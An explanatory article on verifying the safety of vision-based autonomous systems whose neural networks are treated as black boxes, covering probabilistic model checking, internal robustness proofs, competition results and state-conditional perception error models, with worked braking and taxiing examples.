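# Verifying the safety of a system that contains a neural network treated as a black box

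## The system, its parts and the property to be verified

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers routinely use it, and engineers have also applied it to device drivers and communication protocols. In all of these systems, somebody wrote down what each part does. Many newer cars, aircraft and robots contain a neural network that estimates where things are from camera images, and no such description exists for the network. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and it may have millions or billions of numerical weights.

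An analyst can verify a system that contains a neural network by treating the network as a black box, a component known only through its inputs and outputs. The analyst measures how often the network errs in each situation, adds those error rates to a mathematical model of the whole system, and computes the probability that the system breaks a safety rule. Internal (or white-box) verification instead uses the network's weights and architecture. It usually checks local robustness, meaning that the output stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input.

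### The loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical system as a loop of four parts. A sensor, usually a camera, produces an image of the scene. The perception component, a neural network, estimates the system's state from the image. A controller uses the estimate to choose an action. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, determine the new state that results from the action, and the loop repeats with a new image.

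The state consists of the few quantities that matter for control. For an emergency braking system, these could be the car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. For an aircraft taxiing along a centre line, they could be its distance from the line and its heading. The true state is s, the network's estimate of it is s_est, and the action is a. The controller receives only s_est and computes a from it, but the next state depends on a and the true state s. The network can therefore cause harm only through the difference between s_est and s.

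The state is much smaller than the network's input. In the braking example from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020), the networks take colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels and have up to 60 million parameters, while the controller uses a speed and a distance. A model of the system that includes only s, s_est and a can therefore stay small however large the network is.

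Such a model has to treat s_est as random, even though a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single position of the vehicle corresponds to many different images, depending on light, weather and the condition of the camera. The network gets some of those images right and others wrong, so for a given state, the estimate follows a probability distribution.

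Real vehicles are more complicated than the four-part description. The Uber test car discussed below carried one lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras. Mitra and colleagues leave out extra sensors for simplicity, as do most other researchers.

### Why the rule belongs to the loop

A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For a pedestrian detector, the property is the hardest of the three to provide, because a formal statement that the detector is correct would need a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in the original version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the component without an exact specification. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving"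 is easy to write as a formula and does not involve the network. "Never leave the taxiway" is even easier to write, as a fixed limit in metres on the aircraft's distance from the centre line.

Both rules constrain the true state s. The network produces only the estimate s_est, so its output alone cannot satisfy or violate them. If the network gets the aircraft's position wrong in one frame, the controller may steer slightly the wrong way, and a correct estimate in the next frame can correct the course. At the taxiway's edge, the same error may put a wheel on the grass. A car with a perfect network can still crash if its brakes are worn.

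Whether a network's error causes an accident can depend on the rest of the system, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reported by Fortune (2019), but the software then kept changing its classification of her. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and whenever it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, its path prediction assumed that she was travelling in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. The car also had a factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but according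 to the NTSB report, it was deactivated by design during tests of Uber's software. A test of classification accuracy would have counted the wrong labels but missed both their effect on the path prediction and the lack of a backup braking system.

Recalls describe faults at the same level. When Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis in 2026, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described the problem in terms of where the cars went, which was past ramp-closure signs.

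### A small example: three frames to see an obstacle

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and its camera takes three frames after the obstacle comes into range and before it is too late for braking to help. The car brakes if the network detects the obstacle in at least one frame. The network misses the obstacle in each frame with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent. The car fails to brake only if the network misses the obstacle in all three frames, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

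This is already a Markov chain, meaning a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state. The states are "no misses yet", "one miss", "two misses", "detected" and "error". From each of the first three, the chain moves to "detected" with probability 0.9. Otherwise the number of misses rises by one, and a third miss leads to "error". The state has to include the number of misses so far because the probabilities can't depend on anything else about the past.

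Probabilistic model checking is the automatic computation of such probabilities for models far too large to do by hand. The user writes the question in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In the notation of the widely used tool PRISM, which PRISM's *The P operator* sets out, the question here is

P=? [ F error ]

where F stands for "eventually" and P=? asks for a probability. In words: what is the probability of eventually reaching an error state? The taxiway rule takes the same form, with "error" standing for every state in which the aircraft is off the taxiway. The operator G, for "always", expresses the reverse, that the system stays safe throughout, and a step bound such as F<=100 limits the question to the first hundred steps. The bound matters more than it may appear to. If an aircraft in the model taxis for ever and every state leaves some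 chance of going off the edge, the probability of eventually doing so is exactly 1, whatever the quality of the network. A useful question needs either a time limit or an end to the journey.

To answer the query, the tool gives each state an unknown x, the probability of reaching an error from that state. Error states have x = 1, and states from which no error is reachable have x = 0. For every other state, x is the average of the x values of its possible successors, weighted by the transition probabilities. In the braking chain this gives 0.1 for "two misses", then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for "one miss", and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 at the start. Larger models produce more equations of the same kind, which tools usually solve by repeated approximation. The method scales well when the model is regular. For example, one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol used Markov chains with more than ten billion states.

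Now keep the network and change the car.

| Frames available | Probability that the car fails to brake | Expected failures per million obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 10 |

The miss rate is 0.1 in every row, yet the risk differs by a factor of a thousand between the top row and the bottom. The number of frames depends on the car's speed, the strength of its brakes, the range of the camera and the frame rate, none of which is a property of the network. The risk also depends on the braking rule. Designers who worry about needless emergency stops might require a detection in at least two of the three frames. The car then fails if it gets one detection or none, which has probability 0.001 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028, twenty-eight times the original risk. So we cannot judge whether a 10 per cent miss rate is good enough without a description of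 the rest of the loop.

The arithmetic leans heavily on independence, which is a doubtful assumption for pictures of the same object taken a fraction of a second apart.

### Choices without probabilities

A Markov chain needs a probability for everything that can happen, and sometimes nobody can supply it, such as the probability that a pedestrian steps off the kerb at the worst moment. A Markov decision process (MDP) deals with this by adding choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that can choose in one square between going east and going southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The model attaches no probability to the choice itself. A policy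 is a rule that settles every choice, and under a policy the MDP behaves as a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

A robot designer looks for the best policy, whereas a safety analyst who uses the choices to represent an unpredictable environment looks for the worst. The analyst's query is Pmax=? [ F error ], the highest probability of an error under any policy. Suppose traffic determines whether the braking car gets two, three or five frames, and nobody knows how often each case occurs. The analyst represents the number of frames as a choice at the start of the model, and the query returns 0.01, the probability of an error with two frames.

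The network's errors have to be measured because, if they were treated as choices too, the worst case would be a network that misses every frame, and the car would be certain to fail. Seshia and colleagues described a similar problem with environment models in 2020. They complained that a model with no probabilities allows so much behaviour that it produces an overwhelming number of spurious bug reports. They advised using probabilities wherever someone can reliably specify or estimate them, and unweighted choices elsewhere.

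### Randomness and ignorance

The figure of 0.1 in the braking example describes randomness in the world, since the network fails on some images of the obstacle and not on others. But the tester can only estimate that figure from a finite set of images, and the estimate may be wrong. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard names for these two problems. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the process itself, as when a car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force does not reach exactly the same speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when an engineer knows only that a car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Weighing the car more carefully shrinks that range but does not reduce the variability in the acceleration.

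Badings and colleagues also argue that putting a probability distribution over the masses is unjustified without information on how likely each one is. The analyst can instead carry the whole range through the calculation. If the test data show only that the miss rate lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the three-frame car fails with a probability between 0.000512 and 0.001728. A 20 per cent error in the miss rate thus becomes an error of up to 73 per cent in the system risk. The same method can be applied to a full model by using an interval MDP, in which transition probabilities lie within intervals. The tool then computes the worst case over every probability the intervals allow.

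Even when we can assign probabilities to the possible miss rates, we cannot calculate the system risk from their average. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average is 0.1, which would give a system risk of 0.1³, or 0.001. But the car carries one network with one rate, and that rate applies to all three frames. The correct risk is therefore the average of 0.05³ and 0.15³, which is 0.00175. Averaging the rates first understates the risk by over 40 per cent.

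### Where the approach came from

Probabilistic model checking began in the 1980s as a way to verify the correctness of algorithms that make random choices. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace its later development in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. Researchers proposed the temporal logic PCTL, the source of the P operator, for Markov chains in 1994 and extended it to MDPs in 1995. Tools such as PRISM and Storm followed, and engineers used the method to compare two airbag designs against safety standards and to analyse the reliability of satellites. In such reliability work, engineers typically enter a component's failure rate into the model as a number rather than having the tool derive it from the physics of the part. Treating a neural network as a black box means entering its error rate in the same way.

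The other source is a short 2016 white paper by Seshia and colleagues, written for a workshop on safety and control for AI. It lists five obstacles to verifying systems that learn, including the lack of a specification for perception. For that obstacle, they proposed specifying the behavior of the whole system instead. They also called for simplified models of learned components and for carrying any uncertainty about a component's output through to the model of the full system, and they named a relative of the interval MDP as a suitable formalism. The paper outlines most of the later method but contains no computations. The 2020 revision added a step that derives constraints on the perception component's inputs and outputs from the system-level specification.

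Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) made an early attempt to act on the agenda in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They searched for runs of an emergency braking system in which a network's wrong outputs made the entire system fail. Such a search can expose a dangerous design, but if it finds no failures, it does not give a probability of failure. To get that probability, researchers had to measure the network's errors and put them into a Markov model, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

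## Verifying the network from the inside

A trained network is a long but fixed calculation, so anyone who has its weights can try to prove theorems about it. Each theorem combines a condition P on the input x with a condition Q on the output f(x), where f is the function that the network computes. The verification tool has to decide whether

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

It either finds a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or proves that there is none.

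When a network has a few inputs with physical meanings, engineers can write P and Q directly. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and picks one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the requirements, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of five intervals, one for each measurement.

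For a pedestrian detector, nobody can write such a P, for want of a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Researchers usually verify local robustness instead. They take a particular image x̂ and two small numbers, ε and δ, and ask whether

for every x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars denote distance. For images, this is usually the largest change in any single colour value, so ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to 2 on the standard 0 to 255 scale. For a classifier, the second half becomes "the class with the highest score stays the same".

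### How a tool proves it

A typical neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z), a function known as ReLU. The weighted sums are linear, so they are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU at zero.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

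A constraint solver adds the opposite, y > 1.5, as a constraint and searches for an x that satisfies it, which would be a counterexample. Each neuron is either on, with z ≥ 0 and output z, or off, with z ≤ 0 and output 0. Once the solver fixes the state of both neurons, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then y = x, which is at most 1. If h₁ is off and h₂ is on, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. If both are on or both are off, x and y must both be 0. None of the four cases allows y > 1.5, which completes the proof.

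This method is exact, but the number of cases doubles with every neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives about 10⁹⁰ cases. Solvers such as Marabou rule out most of them without checking each one. Still, the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on every instance.

Bound propagation works forwards from the range of the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large at once. Better tools keep the dependence on x by using straight lines as bounds. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and adding the two gives y ≤ 1.

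In larger networks, the lines are often too loose as well. The tool then splits the problem, for example into one part where some neuron is on and another where it is off, and computes new bounds for each part. It keeps splitting the parts it can't settle until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. This combination of bound propagation and branch-and-bound is currently the most successful approach, partly because a graphics processor can work on many parts at once. To prove that a classifier is robust, the tool bounds the right class's score minus each other class's score, and checks that every difference stays positive.

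### How large a network the tools can handle

Research groups compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for thirteen tools. The main track that year had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

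The winner's results on five of the benchmarks show how uneven the picture is.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100 images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
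| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The transformers are tiny, and their designers had cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify. They remain hard because a transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems, but I would not rely on that result. The designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the competition probably would not have caught a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

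The choice of problems also affects the success rates. For the transformers and residual networks, the benchmark organisers left out images that a basic method could already verify. A fairer measure for a whole network is its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a tool also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report this measure for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of object, one network classifies 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, reaches 57.2 per cent accuracy and 35.5 per cent certified accuracy at that ε. Training a network so that more can be proved about it can therefore make it less accurate on ordinary images, which are most of what a car encounters.

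The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the thirteen returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even a correct proof may not hold on the vehicle's computer, because most tools model the network with exact real numbers, while the computer rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that break a certified network once rounding is taken into account. One remedy for bugs is to have the tool write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Researchers have built such a checker for Marabou and proved the checker correct.

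### A robust detector that crashes and a fragile one that doesn't

If the tools were perfect and could handle networks of any size, would a proof of local robustness show that the car is safe?

A detector that answers "no obstacle" to every image is as robust as a network can be. Its output never changes, so it satisfies the robustness formula around every image, for every ε, with δ = 0. But the braking car from the previous section would hit every obstacle in its path if it used this detector.

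Certified accuracy requires the answer at x̂ to be correct as well as stable. This rules out the constant detector, provided that the test set contains an obstacle. The correct answers come from people who labelled the images, so the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled images. Any claim about the images that the car will encounter in use still depends on how well the labelled images represent them.

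Those neighbourhoods are small, even in a VNN-COMP benchmark that replaces pixel changes with real camera movements, which seem more relevant to a vehicle. The best tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are of the order of ten micrometres, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers ten micrometres in a microsecond, and a camera taking 30 frames per second would move a third of a metre with the car between frames.

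A flickering detector might see the obstacle only in every second frame, because tiny differences between consecutive frames flip its answer. A verifier would find counterexamples immediately, and testing would show a miss rate of 50 per cent. But the car has three frames in which to detect the obstacle and needs only one detection to brake. Any three consecutive frames include at least one, so the car always brakes, whereas with the detector that misses 10 per cent of frames independently, it failed once in a thousand approaches.

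Under the stricter braking rule, which requires two detections in three frames, the flickering detector fails whenever the sequence starts with a miss.

Local robustness is also limited because it concerns one image and its neighbours, whereas a vehicle acts on a long sequence of images. Suppose a network consistently estimates an aircraft's heading one degree too far to the left. This constant bias does not violate local robustness. But if the controller steers by that heading alone at 5 metres per second, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres every second, and after a minute it is more than 5 metres from the centre line. A controller that also had a good estimate of the distance from the line would correct the drift.

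Early attempts to build proofs about systems from proofs about networks had the same gap. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal to group a perception network's inputs into regions with predictable behaviour, prove properties of the network on those regions, and use those properties as the network's contract. The network was certain to meet this contract, but nothing ensured that the contract was strong enough to keep the vehicle safe.

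### What sampling can't do

Internal verification is still useful. A proof covers every input in its region, including inputs someone has deliberately chosen to cause an error, and no amount of sampling can do that.

The transformer benchmark allows each of an image's 3,072 colour values to move by one step in either direction. Counting only whole steps, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, around a single starting image. Sampling can support a probabilistic version of robustness, in which the output stays correct with at least a stated probability. But if the network gets one image in a trillion wrong, a million random samples will almost certainly miss the error, while an attacker who uses the network's gradients to search for errors may find it in seconds.

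The traffic-sign results show that high average accuracy does not rule out poor worst-case behaviour. Two of the three networks classify over 95 per cent of German test signs correctly. Yet α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changes the network's answer in 36 of the benchmark's 45 neighbourhoods, counted across all three networks. The largest of these neighbourhoods allow visible changes, but a person would normally still recognise the sign.

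Exhaustive methods also find errors that ordinary attacks miss. Another benchmark contains networks built to have counterexamples that gradient-based search struggles to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on this kind of search, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

Verification covers only attacks that lie inside the region being checked. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside a region that allows only small changes to each pixel. Someone has to think of the sticker before a tool can prove anything about it. Within those limits, engineers can also use facts about the network's internals to build guards that reject suspect inputs while the system runs.

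### Extending the proof to the whole vehicle

To prove that the vehicle itself is safe, a tool has to analyze the whole loop of camera, network, controller and physics. The usual method, reachability analysis, starts with the set of all possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe for the period analyzed. Each computed set is normally a little larger than the true one, and the excess grows with each step, so a long analysis may fail to prove that a safe vehicle is safe.

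Verifying the network is easiest when it is the controller and its inputs are physical quantities. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives a toy example in which a car follows another that moves at constant speed. If the gap is p, the closing speed is v and the car brakes at a rate B, it closes a further distance of v²/2B before the two speeds match. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The network therefore has to brake at a rate of at least B whenever p > v²/2B. A network verifier can check this condition, because it involves only two inputs and one output, and a general theorem prover can show that the condition prevents a collision. The example is meant to show this division of labour, and a car that obeyed the condition would brake far too often. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues built a language called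 Vehicle to connect the two kinds of proof, and used it to verify a simple network-controlled car with imperfect information about its surroundings.

Verisig instead rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that combines differential equations with discrete jumps. It works on networks whose neurons use the sigmoid σ, a smooth S-shaped function, rather than ReLU. The rewriting is possible because the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The vehicle's motion is already modelled as a hybrid system, so an existing tool for such systems can analyse the two together. According to Mitra and colleagues, Verisig has proved safety for simulated racing cars whose network turns lidar readings directly into steering commands. Nobody has scaled it to the convolutional networks that process camera images. Another tool, NNV, accepts such networks, but the user still has to provide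 a model of what the camera sees.

Attala's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (2023), compares the network with an existing controller, which avoids the question of what the network ought to do. RoboChart is a graphical language for designing robot software, with a precise mathematical meaning. Attala takes a RoboChart design, replaces one of its controllers with a network and proves that the new software's outputs differ from the old software's by less than a fixed ε. The old controller must be cyclic and memoryless, meaning that in each cycle it reads all its inputs, then produces its outputs, and stores nothing for the next cycle.

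The thesis applies this to the balance controller of a Segway robot. The original controller computes its output from the error e in the robot's angle and the change d in that error, as k₁e + k₂d, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The main thing to prove about the network f is then

|f(e, d) − (k₁e + k₂d)| < ε

for all permitted e and d. Marabou can check this over intervals of the inputs, and the proof assistant Isabelle handles the logic that connects it to the rest of the software. Attala also proves that the tolerance survives earlier design steps: if a detailed design correctly implements an abstract one, and the network version matches the detailed design to within ε, it matches the abstract one to within ε as well. So a property of the motor commands that engineers have proved for the original software also holds for the network version, with an allowance of ε.

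The guarantee covers the commands that the software sends. Determining whether the Segway stays upright when every command may be off by ε requires a separate analysis of its mechanics. The method also needs an old controller for comparison, and there isn't one for pedestrian detection. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, limit their version to fully connected ReLU networks already trained for control.

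To analyze a vehicle that steers by camera, a verifier needs to know which images the camera could take from a given set of positions. These can be worked out from geometry. In an ideal pinhole camera with focal length F, a point at distance Z and sideways offset X appears at FX/Z on the image. If the scene is a runway with known dimensions, the aircraft's position determines the whole image. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool for automated landing, NNLander-VeriF, that rewrites this camera model as a neural network and attaches it to the front of the network being verified. The combined network takes a position instead of an image, so ordinary verifiers can process it. A different runway requires a new camera network.

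A second geometric method models the scene separately from the camera, building it from triangles as a computer game does. It divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera would record the same image, and follows each region through the loop. There can be as many regions as possible images. Scenes with 800 triangle edges took about an hour to analyze, although a later version that handles whole sets of images at once scales much better. A real street, with trees, rain and reflections, has far more detail than 800 edges can describe.

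The other option is to learn a model of the camera from data. Researchers train an image generator to produce a plausible picture for any given state, then feed its output to the controller network. For the taxiing aircraft, the combined network has just four inputs, which is few enough for current tools to handle: the distance from the centre line, the heading, and two numbers that represent everything else that might alter the picture. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, verifiers must determine whether the output of such a network, with 203,000 parameters, stays close to a simple linear formula in various regions of the state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

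A harder benchmark combines two networks. A generator draws a car at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the drawing. The estimate should match the chosen distance. Of the 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample doesn't show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the car at the wrong distance.

Proofs of this kind hold only for images that the generator can produce. If it has never learned to generate images of low sun on a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover those conditions. The researchers who introduced the method for the taxiing aircraft therefore also measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator captured. Like a test of the network's accuracy, that measurement depends on a finite sample of images.

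## Writing robustness as a probability in the system specification

A proof about every image in a region fails if the network gets a single one wrong. Perception networks do get some images wrong, so a specification they can meet has to permit errors and limit how often they occur. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) likewise concludes that, for robots in general, requirements or guarantees have to be probabilistic if engineers model perception noise as random.

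A limit on a network's error rate means little unless the specification defines which images and which errors count. It is more useful to count only images taken in one particular situation, and only errors that can change what the controller does, than to count every error in a test set. The error rate over a whole test set is easy to measure but is almost no evidence of the vehicle's safety.

### Overall accuracy

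Let X be an image drawn at random from the test set, Y its correct label and f the network. The simplest specification is

P( f(X) = Y ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted error rate. It treats all images and all errors alike.

Suppose we test three obstacle detectors for the braking car on 10,000 images, of which 100 show an obstacle. The car again needs one detection in three independent frames.

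| Detector | Obstacles missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Probability that the car fails to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 99% | 0.001 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 99% | 0.216 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 99% | 1 |

Each detector makes 100 errors, so all three meet the same accuracy specification. Detector C never reports anything.

A real detector shows the same effect. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, ran the object detector YOLOv3 on driving scenes from the public nuScenes collection. Within 10 metres of the car, it found 31 of 152 pedestrians and 165 of 830 other objects. There were also 2,722 cases with nothing in range, all of which count as correct because the researchers chose to ignore false alarms. Overall accuracy is therefore 79 per cent, although the detector found only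 20 per cent of the pedestrians. A detector that never reported anything would score 73 per cent. (YOLOv3 had been trained on a different collection of images, and the researchers picked it to illustrate their method, not because it was a good detector.)

One remedy is a score that gives dangerous errors more weight. *EPSM* (2025) proposes one for object and lane detection together, but warns that it can't guarantee a vehicle's safety. A weighted score is also not the probability of any event, so we cannot use it as a transition probability in a Markov chain.

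### Probabilistic robustness around one input

Probabilistic robustness means that the output stays correct, or unchanged, with at least a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs. The usual version starts from one image x̂ and adds random noise W:

P( f(x̂ + W) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − Δ.

Here C is the set of acceptable outputs and Δ is the permitted probability that an output falls outside C. Unlike local robustness, this version allows some exceptions.

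*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks such statements by sampling. The tool needs only the network's outputs, so it works on a black box. For each noisy input, it computes the signed distance from the output to the boundary of C, which is negative inside C and positive outside. It offers two ways to choose the number of samples.

The first estimates the probability to within a margin h. For this to hold with confidence 1 − β, the number of samples N must satisfy

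N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2h²).

The second, scenario optimization, uses only the worst sample. If that sample is inside C and N is at least about 1.58 × (1 + ln(1/β)) / Δ, the specification holds with confidence 1 − β.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both methods on a handwritten-digit classifier. They took an image of a 7 that the network classified correctly, added Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 to every pixel, and required the answer to remain "7" with probability 0.99. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the first method needed 38,005 samples for a margin of 0.01, and the second needed 1,251. The classifier did not meet the specification.

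The second method needs less computation, but it does not approve a classifier that gives even one wrong answer. A classifier that errs on one noisy image in a thousand has a tenth of the permitted error rate. The chance that it classifies all 1,251 samples correctly is 0.999¹²⁵¹, or about 29 per cent, so it would usually fail the test.

If a specification fails, SAVER can compute how much larger C would have to be. In one example, the sampled function is a whole simulated aircraft that taxis using camera images with added noise. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line and should be within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres, with probability 0.9. It did not meet this specification in a test of 381 simulated runs, which took two hours. The first method then widened the limit to 1.9 metres and the second to 2.25 metres. The second limit supports the full 90 per cent, but the first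 is only the distance within which 90 per cent of the simulated runs ended. Since the margin h was 0.1, the true probability of ending within 1.9 metres could be as low as 80 per cent.

When the sampled function is the network alone, the result is hard to use in a model of the vehicle because it applies to one image x̂, and the vehicle will never receive exactly that image again. The noise is also artificial because it changes each pixel independently, whereas a shadow or a wet road changes thousands of neighbouring pixels together.

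### Errors in each state

A specification that fits into a model of the system has to connect the estimate s_est with the true state s. Let D_s be the distribution of images that the sensor produces when the true state is s. The state-conditional probability of an estimate is

p(s_est | s) = P( f(X) = s_est ), where X is drawn from D_s.

A state-conditional specification sets a limit for each state separately:

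for every s: P( f(X) ∈ A(s) ) ≥ 1 − α(s), where X is drawn from D_s.

A(s) is the set of estimates that are acceptable in state s. Both A and α can vary with the state, so an engineer could demand more of the network near the edge of the taxiway than on the centre line. Together, the probabilities p(s_est | s) form a perception error model, which replaces both the sensor and the network.

Neither formula requires defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Whoever collects the test images only has to know the true state when the camera took each one, for example from a precise positioning system or from human labels.

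Overall accuracy is an average of the state-conditional accuracies, weighted by how common each state is in the test set:

P( correct ) = Σ_s w(s) × P( correct | s ).

This explains why accuracy could hide the differences between the three detectors. States with an obstacle had a total weight of 0.01, so failing in all of them could lower accuracy by only one percentage point. A network that always fails in a dangerous state with a weight of 0.001 can still be 99.9 per cent accurate. Dangerous states tend to have small weights in recorded driving because drivers try to avoid them.

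The state-conditional form still averages over everything s leaves out. If a detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles in dry weather and 42 per cent in rain, and a fifth of the images show rain, its overall miss rate is 10 per cent. That rate is correct for a randomly chosen image, but it is too high for a dry journey and too low for a rainy one. The form also describes one image at a time, so it doesn't capture whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. And if the state is continuous, such as a distance in metres, the analyst has to divide it into intervals and assume that the error rates are roughly constant within each.

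### Errors that change what the controller does

For a taxiing aircraft, s may consist of two numbers, but a street can contain any number of pedestrians, cars and bins, so no test set could cover every arrangement. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) reduces the number of cases based on what the controller uses.

They start from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector reported each true class as each class. Ordinary confusion matrices count objects. Theirs counts frames, and its labels are sets of propositions that the controller acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is another obstacle". Two propositions give four possible labels: pedestrian only, obstacle only, both, or neither. They also make a separate matrix for each range of distances, in steps of 10 metres up to 100 metres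 in the 2023 paper. If N_k(r, t) is the number of frames in distance range k with true label t and reported label r, then

p_k(r | t) = N_k(r, t) / Σ_r′ N_k(r′, t).

This is the state-conditional form again, with the distance range and the true propositions as the state.

The proposition labels matter when several pedestrians stand together, because a car that has to stop for one pedestrian also has to stop for five and doesn't need to detect them all. YOLOv3 found 20 per cent of the pedestrians within 10 metres, but it reported at least one pedestrian in 27 of the 101 frames that contained any (27 per cent).

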